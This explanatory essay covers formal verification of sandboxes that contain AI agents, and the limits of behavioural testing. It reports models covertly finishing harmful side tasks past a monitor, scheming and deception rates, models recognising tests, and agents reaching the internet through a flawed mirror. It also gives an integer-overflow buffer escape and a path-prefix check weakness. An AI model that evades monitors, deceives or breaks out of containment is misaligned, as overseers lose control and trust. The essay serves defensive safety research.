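# Formal verification of the software that contains AI systems

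## What holds an AI agent in, and what it means to verify it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit meets a precise description of what it must do. Chip makers have relied on it for decades, and researchers have applied it to compilers, cryptographic libraries and a few operating-system kernels. It now has a new use in containing AI agents. An agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and fetch web pages, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Companies run agents inside a *sandbox*, the software and hardware that restrict what the agent's code can read, change or contact. Most of a sandbox is ordinary software, some of it decades old, and a bug in it can let the agent escape. Proofs about that software might therefore give a guarantee that does not depend on how the model behaves. The strength of that guarantee depends on which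 layer of the sandbox the proof covers and exactly what it proves.

### One command on its way down

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a spreadsheet. The model's output includes a command to run a short Python script, which opens the file and downloads a charting library.

That command first reaches the agent framework, the program that turns the model's output into actions. *Sandboxing*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to the testing framework Inspect, describes a common arrangement in which the framework's main process handles the tool call, while the shell command or Python code that the call requests runs in a separate environment. A framework can also refuse a request. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) built a version of the small framework PocketFlow that permits file reads only inside one configured folder and tool calls only from an approved list.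 Frameworks are mostly written in Python or JavaScript, so their developers rarely manage memory directly, though the standard Python interpreter is itself a C program.

The script then starts inside a container, which on Linux is a bundle of kernel features. Namespaces give the script its own view of users, process numbers and network interfaces, control groups cap its memory and processor time, and a filter called seccomp-bpf limits its *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the kernel, such as to open a file or send bytes. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) regard the filter as the most important of these barriers. They also consider it awkward, because a filter loose enough not to break programs can leave much of the kernel within the script's reach. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224.

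When the script opens the spreadsheet, it sends a request to the operating-system kernel. In a plain container, that is the host's Linux kernel, which every other container on the machine shares and which has tens of millions of lines of mostly C code. A kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on running agents in small virtual machines.

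Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host kernel. It is a Go program that handles the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own calls to the host. If the script requests its process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table without calling the host kernel. If the script reads from a pipe that another sandboxed process is filling, gVisor may need a host call to make one process wait for the other. The gVisor developers argue that an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and Linux, which share no code, to break out. Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service sits in a gVisor container, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

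A hypervisor goes further and gives the script a whole virtual machine with its own *guest* kernel. An attacker can take over that kernel completely and still be confined to the virtual machine. The hypervisor takes control only at certain events, such as when the guest uses its virtual disk or network card. On Linux, two components written in C usually do this work. KVM, part of the Linux kernel, runs the virtual processor. QEMU, a virtual machine monitor that runs as an ordinary program, imitates the disks, network cards and other devices. In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code and KVM another 120,000.

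Amazon Web Services built Firecracker for its Lambda service. It replaces QEMU with about 50,000 lines of Rust, and is that small largely because it emulates fewer devices. Agent-hosting services such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox use it because a hostile agent would have to get past the virtual machine monitor to reach the host, according to *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxing coding agents on Macs. But Firecracker replaces only QEMU. It still depends on a great deal of C code in KVM and the rest of the host's Linux kernel, which handles Firecracker's disk traffic and scheduling.

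At the lowest level, the processor separates virtual machines using tables that map each one to its own memory. Processors also leak information, and in Spectre-family attacks one program uses traces left in shared hardware to infer another's data. The gVisor developers say gVisor does not stop these attacks.

The script still has to download its library. Before July 2026, OpenAI's research containers were supposed to fetch packages from internal mirrors instead of the public registries, behind a network boundary that the company controlled separately from the container. That month, agents reached the internet through a flaw in the mirror service, and OpenAI has since committed to virtual-machine sandboxes and two independent layers of network control for high-risk code. Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale when the proxy it had written itself failed, although its hypervisors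 and gVisor proved dependable. Network services are written in many languages, including C (the web server nginx), C++ (the proxy Envoy), Java and Go. UK AISI's sandboxing protocol treats the network as a separate axis of isolation from tooling (what the model may call) and host (whether its code can break into the machine underneath), and a proof about a hypervisor covers only the host.

### Steering the model and restricting its code

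None of these layers depends on what the model is trying to do. A *behavioural safeguard*, by contrast, influences or monitors the model's conduct. For example, testers probe the model before release, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, classifiers screen its outputs and monitors look for suspicious actions. Anthropic's engineers point out that models are probabilistic, so training and classifiers can shape what an agent tends to do but cannot determine what it is able to do.

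A sandbox makes an agent unable to take prohibited actions, except when an input triggers a bug in the sandbox, and it may fail every time on that input. An agent that can write and run thousands of programs has many chances to come across such an input. Verification attempts to show that none exist.

### How a length check fails in C

Programmers write kernels and hypervisors in C and C++ because these languages give direct control of memory with little loss of speed, but the programmer must check that each read and write stays within bounds. An array in C is little more than an address, so a write to the five-thousandth byte of a four-thousand-byte buffer overwrites whatever is stored there. *Memory safety* is the absence of reads and writes outside the memory that a program is entitled to use.

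The other hazard is *integer overflow*, when an arithmetic result is too large for its storage. A 32-bit unsigned number holds values up to 4,294,967,295, and adding one to that maximum wraps it round to zero. Signed overflow is worse because in C it is *undefined behaviour*, which means the language standard places no requirement on what the program does. Compilers may assume that signed overflow never happens, so if a programmer adds two signed numbers and then tests whether the sum overflowed, the compiler may delete the test.

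An invented example puts the two hazards together. A virtual network card lets a guest write into a 4,096-byte buffer on the host. The guest supplies a starting position and a length, both 32-bit unsigned numbers, and the card's code contains these lines:

```c
if (offset + len > 4096) return ERROR;
memcpy(buffer + offset, data, len);
```

If the offset is 4,000 and the length is 200, the sum is 4,200 and the code rejects the copy. But an offset of 4,294,967,196 and a length of 300 make the sum wrap round to 200, which passes the check. On a 64-bit machine the copy then puts 300 bytes almost four gigabytes past the start of the buffer, in memory that the guest should never be able to touch. Most writes like this would only crash the program, but some would do more than that. To avoid computing the sum, the code should first reject any `len` above 4,096, and then any `offset` above `4096 -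 len`.

With the same mistake in Go, the number would still wrap around, but the program would stop at the copy, before the write. The guest could crash its network card this way, but it would not escape. The gVisor developers accepted some loss of speed to get Go's built-in bounds checks and its protection against use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Rust gives similar protection except in passages that programmers mark as `unsafe`, and a virtual machine monitor needs a few of those.

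### The ladder of assurance

There are several ways to check whether the network card is safe, and the stronger ones generally take more work.

*Testing* runs the code on chosen inputs. Lengths of 0, 200, 4,096 and 5,000 at ordinary offsets all give the right answer, since sums of that size never wrap. *Fuzzing* automatically generates millions of inputs and looks for crashes. About one in a million random pairs of 32-bit numbers wrongly passes the check, so a fuzzer would probably find one within seconds. But if the same two lines come after a checksum, or require a particular series of earlier requests, random inputs may never reach them.

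An *SMT solver*, such as Microsoft's Z3, is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. It finds the fault without running the code. In a *pattern search*, the engineer picks out expressions with a suspicious form and queries the solver about each one. For the network card, she asks whether there are two 32-bit numbers whose wrapped sum is at most 4,096 but whose true sum is more, and the solver returns a pair like the one above. For the repaired check, the solver reports that no pair with a true sum above 4,096 gets through, a result that covers all 18 billion billion combinations. However, each query covers only one expression, not the code around it. Code elsewhere may already keep the numbers small, which would make the alarm false, or it may release the buffer too early, which the query does not check.

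*Bounded model checking* keeps the surroundings. The tool unrolls the program's loops a fixed number of times, turns the result into one large formula and gives that to a solver. If a guest can send a chain of writes, the tool might cover every chain of up to eight, in which case it would miss a bug that needs a ninth.

To remove the bound, the engineer needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the first write and that every write preserves. One example is that the buffer still refers to 4,096 bytes of live memory. An invariant holds for chains of any length. Solvers can complete many such proofs with a little guidance. Larger proofs usually need a *proof assistant*, such as Isabelle/HOL or Rocq (formerly Coq), in which people write the argument and the software checks every step.

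A proof rules out only the errors that its statement covers. A memory-safe network card can still store a guest's bytes backwards, or always at position zero. A proof of *functional correctness* excludes those errors because it compares the code with a full description of the result, which specifies the new value of each byte that should change and requires all others to stay the same. But if the description omits clearing the buffer when the card passes from one guest to the next, correct code may still give the second guest the first one's data. A proof of *isolation* addresses such leaks directly. It usually establishes *noninterference*, which means that nothing one guest does or holds affects what another observes, except through flows that the design permits.

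| Method | What a clean result means |
|---|---|
| Testing | The chosen inputs gave the right results. |
| Fuzzing | None of the generated inputs caused a failure that the fuzzer could detect. |
| Pattern search with a solver | No values make the examined expressions go wrong in the way asked about. |
| Bounded model checking | No run up to the chosen length breaks the stated property. |
| Proof of memory safety | No run of any length touches memory outside the program's entitlement. |
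| Proof of functional correctness | Every run does exactly what the specification requires. |
| Proof of isolation | No guest affects what another observes, beyond the permitted flows. |

Moon and Varshney place today's production sandboxes, including Firecracker, on the lower part of this ladder because engineers have audited them but not formally verified them. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let a user gain privileges and was present for nearly a decade. A few kernels and hypervisor components are at the top, including seL4 and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine.

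### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about the network card covers only the network card. All the components that must work correctly for the isolation to hold make up the *trusted computing base*, where "trusted" means that everyone has to rely on them, whether or not they are reliable. For a plain container, the base includes the whole Linux kernel. For a Firecracker virtual machine, it includes Firecracker, KVM, the host kernel and the processor, and Agache and colleagues concede that reusing Linux components left them with a larger base. People who want proofs want small systems because every line in the base must be either proved correct or taken on trust.

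Even a component with a proof depends on three things that the proof does not establish. One is the *specification*, the precise statement in logic of what the program must do or never do. A checker can confirm that the code meets the specification, but people must judge whether it captures what they wanted. The uncleared buffer shows how easily a requirement can be left out. Moon and Varshney list a mismatch between the written policy and the intended one among the ways their own verified framework could still fail.

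A proof also depends on its *model of the language and machine*, a mathematical description of C and the processor that can be wrong where it matters. If the model treats `offset` and `len` as integers of unlimited size, their sum never wraps, the faulty check is correct in the model, and the engineer gets a valid proof about code that lets a guest write outside its buffer. Unlimited integers are the default in Dafny, the verification language that Moon and Varshney use. The default is safe in their case because the verified code compiles to Python, whose integers do not wrap either. Rewriting the same design in C with 32-bit integers would require a new proof. Most models also omit timing, so they do not cover Spectre-style leaks.

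The last thing that must be trusted is the *checker*, since a bug in it could let a false proof through. Isabelle and Rocq reduce this risk by checking every proof step with a small core that outsiders can examine. With tools that rely on an SMT solver, users usually have to trust far more code. Z3, one such solver, is a large C++ program.

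## The theoretical case: a guarantee that holds whatever the AI does

A proof that the network card's length check is correct has to cover every offset and length that a guest could send. It therefore holds whether the values come from a student's buggy program, a criminal's exploit or a language model's script, since all three can send only pairs of 32-bit values. The same reasoning applies to a whole container. If a proof treats the AI as an arbitrary source of actions, its conclusion does not depend on the AI's motives, training or skill, because no step uses any fact about them.

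Proofs about the AI itself are much harder to get. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable, but defines complete control as full predictability of the AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. A proof about a container doesn't require predicting the AI's actions, because a program that correctly refuses every request to open a certain file will also refuse the unexpected ones.

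### The AI as an unconstrained oracle

Moon and Varshney turn this idea into a theorem. They represent the AI as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings the proof leaves unspecified. In Dafny, the oracle is a method with no body, so the verifier can use only the method's return type, `Action`, which lists the kinds of actions the framework lets an agent take. Any proof about the rest of the program must therefore hold for every possible `Action`.

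The container is a *transition system*, with a set of states and a starting state. At each step the AI, modeled as an oracle, supplies an action *a*. The container moves from its current state *s* to a new state *s′* and emits a *boundary event* *e*, which represents the effect on the outside world. If the container rejects the action, the event is "no effect". A *boundary policy* Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) is a condition that each step either meets or breaks. The policy restricts what the container emits but lets the AI request any action.

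Consider a toy agent with two actions. READ opens a confidential file, and SEND posts a message to the internet. The policy is that no message may go out once the agent has read the file. An abstract model of the container needs only one piece of state, a flag called `tainted`, which starts as false. READ sets the flag to true. SEND posts a message if the flag is false and has no effect if it is true. The model clearly obeys the policy, because nothing ever sets the flag back to false. The real program, however, counts reads instead of keeping a flag:

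```
READ: reads = reads + 1; open the file
SEND: if reads == 0, post the message
```

To show that the result also holds for the program, the engineer proves a *refinement*, meaning that the model allows everything the program does. She first decides which states correspond. Here, a false flag corresponds to a count of zero, and a true flag to any higher count. Moon and Varshney's definition then sets three conditions.

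The *initial-state* condition requires the two starting states to correspond, and they do, since the flag starts as false and the count as zero. *Step simulation* requires that whenever the states correspond and the program takes a step, the model can take a step on the same action that produces a matching event and ends in a corresponding state. On READ, the flag becomes true and the count rises above zero. On SEND, neither changes, and the program posts a message exactly when the model does. *Safety preservation* requires that if the model's step meets its policy, the program's matching step meets the program's version of the policy, which is to post only when the count is zero.

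Suppose the programmer stores `reads` in eight bits, which hold values up to 255. On the 256th READ, the count wraps around to zero while the model's flag stays true. Step simulation fails, and the engineer cannot complete the proof. The fault is in the program, because an agent that reads the file 256 times can then send out what it found. Matching the states differently would not help, since the program can now post a message that the model never posts. The faulty program still posts only when the count is zero, so it would pass a check of that rule alone.

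The soundness theorem has two premises. One is that the model meets its policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions. The other is that the program refines the model. It follows that the program meets its own policy at every step, whatever the oracle does.

The proof is a short induction. Take any AI and any run of the program. The initial states of the program and the model correspond, by the initial-state condition. If their states correspond after some number of steps, then by step simulation the model can take a step that uses the AI's next action, and their states correspond again. Repeating this gives a run of the model with the AI's sequence of actions. The model meets its policy for every sequence of actions, so it does so throughout this run. By safety preservation, the program therefore meets the policy at each step too.

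The AI in this argument can be any function from the history so far to a next action. It can learn from rejections, plan thousands of steps ahead or choose at random, and the same induction still works. Simulation proofs of this kind are decades old. Moon and Varshney's contribution is to put an AI agent in the place of the unknown environment. The theorem achieves this generality by covering only what the container lets out. A container that refuses every action would satisfy the policy but be useless. The theorem also doesn't cover deception or manipulation, because whether a message deceives depends on its meaning, not on what kind of action it is.

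### What the PocketFlow proof covers

PocketFlow is a framework of about 100 lines in which an agent is a graph of nodes. After each node runs, a dispatch loop uses the resulting action to choose the next node. Moon and Varshney verified a Dafny version of this loop with four kinds of action. Their policy limits file reads and tool calls and caps the number of steps an agent can take. When they gave the compiled Python program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones.

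Language models wrote most of the specification and proof, in a pipeline of seven phases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the formal definitions and repaired proofs that Dafny rejected. Moon and Varshney had the model derive the safety property from the interface and a fixed template, without access to the implementation, because a model that can see the code while writing the specification may just describe what the code already does. The code would trivially satisfy such a specification. In later phases, the models could see the implementation but could not change the property.

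A specification can also be so weak that almost any program would satisfy it. The pipeline ran three checks before the final proof attempt. First, the Dafny code had to parse and pass type checking within 30 seconds. Second, the pipeline stripped the proof's invariant down to almost nothing and emptied the supporting lemmas, and Dafny had to reject the result. Third, a language model planted a plausible mistake in the proof file, and Dafny had to reject that version too.

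Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times, on a file-reading agent and a document-retrieval agent, with and without the information barrier. Everything passed all three gates, and Dafny completed every proof, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

One of the proofs nevertheless gave no protection. The document-retrieval agent should open only approved documents, but the template had no field for documents, only a list of tool calls and a list of approved tools. With the barrier in place, the model recorded each opened document as a "tool call", so the rule that every tool call must be approved had some effect. Without the barrier, the model left the list empty because the agent made no tool calls. The rule was then true at every step because there were no tool calls to check. Moon and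 Varshney call this *silent abstention*, and none of their gates caught it. They propose a further check that each list in the policy can acquire an entry.

The file rule in the published lemma raises a similar question. It requires `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)` for every path the agent reads. If `StartsWith` compares text, as its name suggests, then `/work/../private` counts as inside `/work`, although an operating system would go up a folder at the two dots and open something outside. `/workbench` would also count, unless the configured folder name ends in a slash. In both cases the theorem would remain valid, but it would prove only that the path's text starts with the folder's name, not that the file is in the folder. Code that runs before the check could prevent this by working out each path's true location, but someone would then have to verify or trust that code.

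### Moving the boundary down

The theorem applies to a deployed agent only if every external effect available to the agent passes through the modelled interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, also treats the model as an adversarial oracle and similarly assumes that the surrounding software can intercept every tool call.

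That assumption is reasonable for an agent that can only read files and call a few fixed tools, but much less so for one that can run code. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if a framework offers a general shell command, the guarantee is only as strong as whatever confines the shell. In the example of the Python script that summarised a spreadsheet, the framework receives and approves one action, "run this script". The script then opens files and network connections through system calls that don't go back through the framework, so a proof about the framework covers only the script's launch.

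The same induction works one layer down, with the script as the oracle, each system call as an action, and the kernel as the container. With a virtual machine, the whole guest, including its kernel, is the oracle and the hypervisor is the container. Applying the argument to the Linux kernel takes more work, because the kernel is vastly larger than PocketFlow and accepts far more kinds of request. Moon and Varshney leave the kernel, sandbox and hardware unverified, and recommend running their framework inside a conventional sandbox to contain failures below it.

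Each lower proof needs its own version of effect exclusivity. For example, a proof about a kernel assumes that programs can affect one another only in ways that its model of the processor describes. The chain of proofs ends at the hardware, where people have to trust the chip or find a different kind of evidence that it matches the model.

### Noninterference

An engineer working on an agent framework can list the effects she wants to forbid. This is harder in the kernel, where programs perform billions of memory operations every second and the same operation may be harmless or disastrous depending on whose memory it touches. Noninterference avoids the need for a list. Suppose that guest A runs an AI agent, guest B runs a hospital database, and the machine is run twice from the same starting state, with B doing the same things both times. In one run A executes some program, and in the other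 it does nothing. If B observes the same things in both runs for every program that A could execute, then A does not interfere with B.

This covers damage to the database, but the hospital also wants its records to stay secret. For that, the engineer reverses the roles and shows that if the two runs start with different patient records but A does the same things in both, A's observations are identical. The agent then cannot learn anything about the records, whatever it does.

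Because noninterference compares two runs, a policy such as Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*), which applies to only one step of one run, cannot express it. Ordinary refinement does not always preserve noninterference either. Suppose that the model of a hypervisor lets it give B any free page of memory. A program refines this model whatever rule it uses to choose the page. But if the rule depends on how much memory A has used, and B can see which page it received, B learns something about A even though the model allows every step the program takes. To prevent such leaks, engineers have to remove these choices from the model wherever a guest could observe the result, or prove separately that the program makes them without using the other guest's data. Researchers have done this for a few real kernels.

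Complete noninterference would also make most agents useless, since they need to download packages and return results. The policy therefore includes exceptions. It might let A affect the internet, but only through a proxy. A proof would then establish that A has no other route to the internet. What the proxy forwards would need its own specification and proof.

### How much of the world a proof has to describe

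Containment proofs are a narrow case of a larger and more contested proposal. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of safety-critical AI systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees. Each guarantee has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. The proposal works with any method of building or containing the AI, but the verifier must approve the AI's outputs before they take effect. The paper's examples include a data centre that keeps its tenants isolated, verified replacements for old software, and an AI that designs geoengineering schemes to stabilise the climate.

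These examples need very different world models. The model for the data centre's isolation mostly describes programming languages and processors, while the one for geoengineering has to describe the climate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much an imperfect model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. It is also hard to estimate ε when a capable AI may be looking for situations in which the model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach moves the problem to the world model, which someone still has to show matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that theirs makes them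 explicit.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). They point out that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. People can use a proof from an AI they do not trust, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker for the Metamath proof language can be written in about 300 lines of Python.

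Their argument that only proof is enough rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they reason, some sequence of events must violate any safety property that has no proof, and a hostile AGI may find that sequence. For a fixed, finite machine this is right in principle, because a complete check of the reachable states would itself be a proof. But a single megabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8,388,608 possible states, so a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find or write down. A kernel that nobody has proved safe may therefore still be safe, but the argument does establish that people cannot be certain either way without a proof.

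Tegmark and Omohundro also underestimate how hard it is to write specifications. They consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But an attacker who guesses a password has valid credentials, so a computer could meet that specification and still let the attacker in.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues against both proposals on the grounds that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that provably cannot synthesise dangerous DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would mean simulating a human body for years, whereas in 2022 a leading effort simulated 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. The simulation would also need detailed data about its starting conditions, and a map of one-millionth of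 a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. One reader replied that this was unfair because the proposals include narrower goals, such as a synthesiser that cannot make certain listed pathogens. A machine can check a list without simulating a human body, but the list will omit any pathogen that nobody has thought of.

Dickson's most useful example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to check the landing software for internal faults. This did not guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor was defective. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

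Unlike a landing, which is a physical event in which software plays a part, an escape from a sandbox through a kernel bug takes place almost entirely in software. A specification of isolation refers to memory, registers and messages, and does not have to define harm or describe a human body. Dickson himself thinks proofs about code are achievable and worth pursuing. He expects AI to be little help with physical modelling in the near future, but accepts that it will probably help with theorem proving, which is a large part of verifying a kernel.

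His objection about complexity applies again wherever the policy permits a flow of information. If an agent is allowed to send its user a DNA sequence, proofs about the sandbox can establish that the sequence left by the approved route, but not whether it is dangerous, which is again a question about biology.

Starting conditions matter for containers too, though engineers can control them far more easily than the state of a human body. Engineers can set and inspect the memory contents a kernel starts from, but they can still get the starting conditions wrong. The proof for the toy container assumed that a new run begins with an agent that has read nothing. If someone restarts the container while the agent keeps its notes, the count returns to zero and the agent can send out the file it read earlier.

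Dickson's distinction between symbols and the world applies fully to the processor. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, and Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to extend to the hardware for this reason. Manufacturers design chips to behave like the symbol systems described in their manuals, so a model of a chip is far more accurate than a model of a cell. The chip model is still an approximation, though, and an agent that can run any program has many ways to search for places where the model is wrong.

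Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a real machine matches the one in the proof. A company that runs its own sandbox can compile the verified code itself and check that its servers run the result. Its customers and regulators see only the answers sent over the internet, so they would have to inspect the servers or trust the company.

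## What testing, refusal training and monitoring can establish

Customers who cannot inspect a company's servers can still read its test results. When large AI companies release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, which reports how the model behaved in testing. Much of the evidence about behavioural safeguards comes from these cards, and most of it is counts, such as how many harmful requests the model refused. A count can show that failures are rare, but how rare it can show them to be depends on the number of trials and on whether the trials resemble real use.

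### Refusals, classifiers and monitors in numbers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a test of refusal training with harmful prompts in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The bare model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the prompts. On claude.ai, where Anthropic's written instructions precede every conversation, it responded harmlessly to 99.53%. The instructions therefore cut failures more than tenfold without any change to the model. Companies that build agents on the bare model have to write such instructions themselves.

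Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures on drug questions were answers that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would refuse to attack a kernel. There is also a tradeoff between refusal and usefulness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, reports that the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other in the comparison but refused malicious requests least often.

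An output classifier is a separate check that can stop a response while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A *probe*, a simple formula over the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes, screens all traffic using little computation. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model that reads the response together with the request. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Red-teamers, who attack a system so that its owners can fix it, spent more than 1,700 hours without finding one technique that drew fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

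OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring, from probes and a model that reviews transcripts to human responders. To measure how much a monitor misses, Anthropic used LinuxArena, a test from Redwood Research and EquiStamp. The test tells an agent to do an ordinary job on a real Linux machine and, without arousing suspicion, to complete a harmful one as well, such as copying out a credential. The monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, read everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning. Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful job unnoticed in about 13% of attempts when it reasoned at length and 22% when it did not. These rates are close to a worst case because Anthropic used an automated search to find the instructions that made each model stealthiest.

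In everyday use at Anthropic, monitors flagged Fable 5.1 for working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. But that figure includes only what the monitors caught, and the LinuxArena result suggests they would miss some of what a model tried to hide. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

Nearly all these figures come from the companies that sell the models. Outside review of the internal tests is only beginning. In November 2026, the research group Transluce agreed to spend six weeks on site examining OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

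### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each run of a model fails independently with the same unknown probability *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* runs without a failure, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The largest remaining *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so this largest *p* is about 3/*n*.

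Ten thousand runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 300 in a million. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the runs cannot establish that.

| Clean, independent runs | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2.7% | 27,000 |
| 1,100 | 0.27% | 2,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

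If each run is an hour of agent work, three million runs take about 340 years of machine time. A large company could spread this over many machines, but it would have to start again for each new model. Anthropic's broadest behavioural test uses about 4,100 sessions per model, in which another model probes the one under study. Even if none of them showed a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 730 in a million. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare to characterise in any feasible number of sessions. It calls this "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations", and a proof about a container does not have it.

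The bound also depends on counting the runs correctly. Anthropic tested how well Fable 5.1 resists *prompt injection*, in which text on a web page or in a file is written to take control of an agent that reads it. The test made ten attempts in each of 110 browser environments. With all safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the bound would be 2,700 in a million.

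The attempts were probably not independent. When Anthropic switched the safeguards off, 29 attempts succeeded, all in ten environments, whereas independent successes would have been spread over about 26. If one attempt fails in an environment, the next nine will probably fail too, so the test is closer to 110 independent trials than to 1,100, and the upper bound on the success rate is closer to 2.7%.

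### When the attacker adapts

A failure rate also depends on the attacker. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on 40 coding scenarios with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each. With Anthropic's injection probes on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and 12.80% of its attempts against the same model succeeded. The number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 18 to 36. Anthropic thinks the stronger attacker had an advantage over a real one because it had trained on the same scenarios. Even so, the success rate of one set of attacks is not an upper limit for other attacks.

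With the probes off, the stronger attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts. In every successful attempt, the response came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers requests that Fable's cybersecurity classifier flags. The classifier, a safeguard against misuse, had routed work to a model that was easier to hijack. Testing the new model and the classifier separately would probably not have revealed this.

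Similarly, nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a technique that worked fully on all eight questions against an earlier version of the weapons classifiers. Experts outside the programme later did, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The 3/*n* bound assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tests, but people trying to break a safeguard look for inputs that the tests left out.

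### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study in which they trained models to reason about written rules against scheming before acting. According to *When AIs Scheme*, a blog summary of the study, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13.0% to 0.4% after the training. But the share of samples in which a model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated rose from about 2% to about 4.5%. These cases are too few to explain the whole improvement, though a model may recognise more tests than it mentions. On another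 test, which OpenAI built from production data, o3's deception rate fell by only about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%.

Newer models mention tests far more often than older ones. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real coding work. Depending on the model, they remarked that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

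All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many had misjudged its purpose. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when the model thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately. Still, the result suggests that awareness of a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

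The 3/*n* bound is weaker when the model recognises tests, because only the runs it takes for real work show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. Suppose 10,000 test runs show no failures, but the model recognises the test in 83.7% of them. That leaves 1,630 useful runs, and the bound rises from 300 failures per million runs to about 1,800.

The number of useful runs may be smaller still, because models do not always say when they recognise a test. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In one simulated conversation, the model supported a lonely user over many months and behaved well. Neither side mentioned a test, but the tool's output repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise. Such translations may be wrong, so this evidence is only suggestive.

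A model could also avoid detection by misbehaving very rarely. If it misbehaved once in 100,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs would miss it about 90% of the time, but it would misbehave about 100 times in ten million runs of real use. Current models seem bad at deliberately acting at a low rate. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action 1% of the time, without giving it a source of randomness or a procedure to follow, it never took the action in 4,000 samples.

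### Tests with the safeguards switched off

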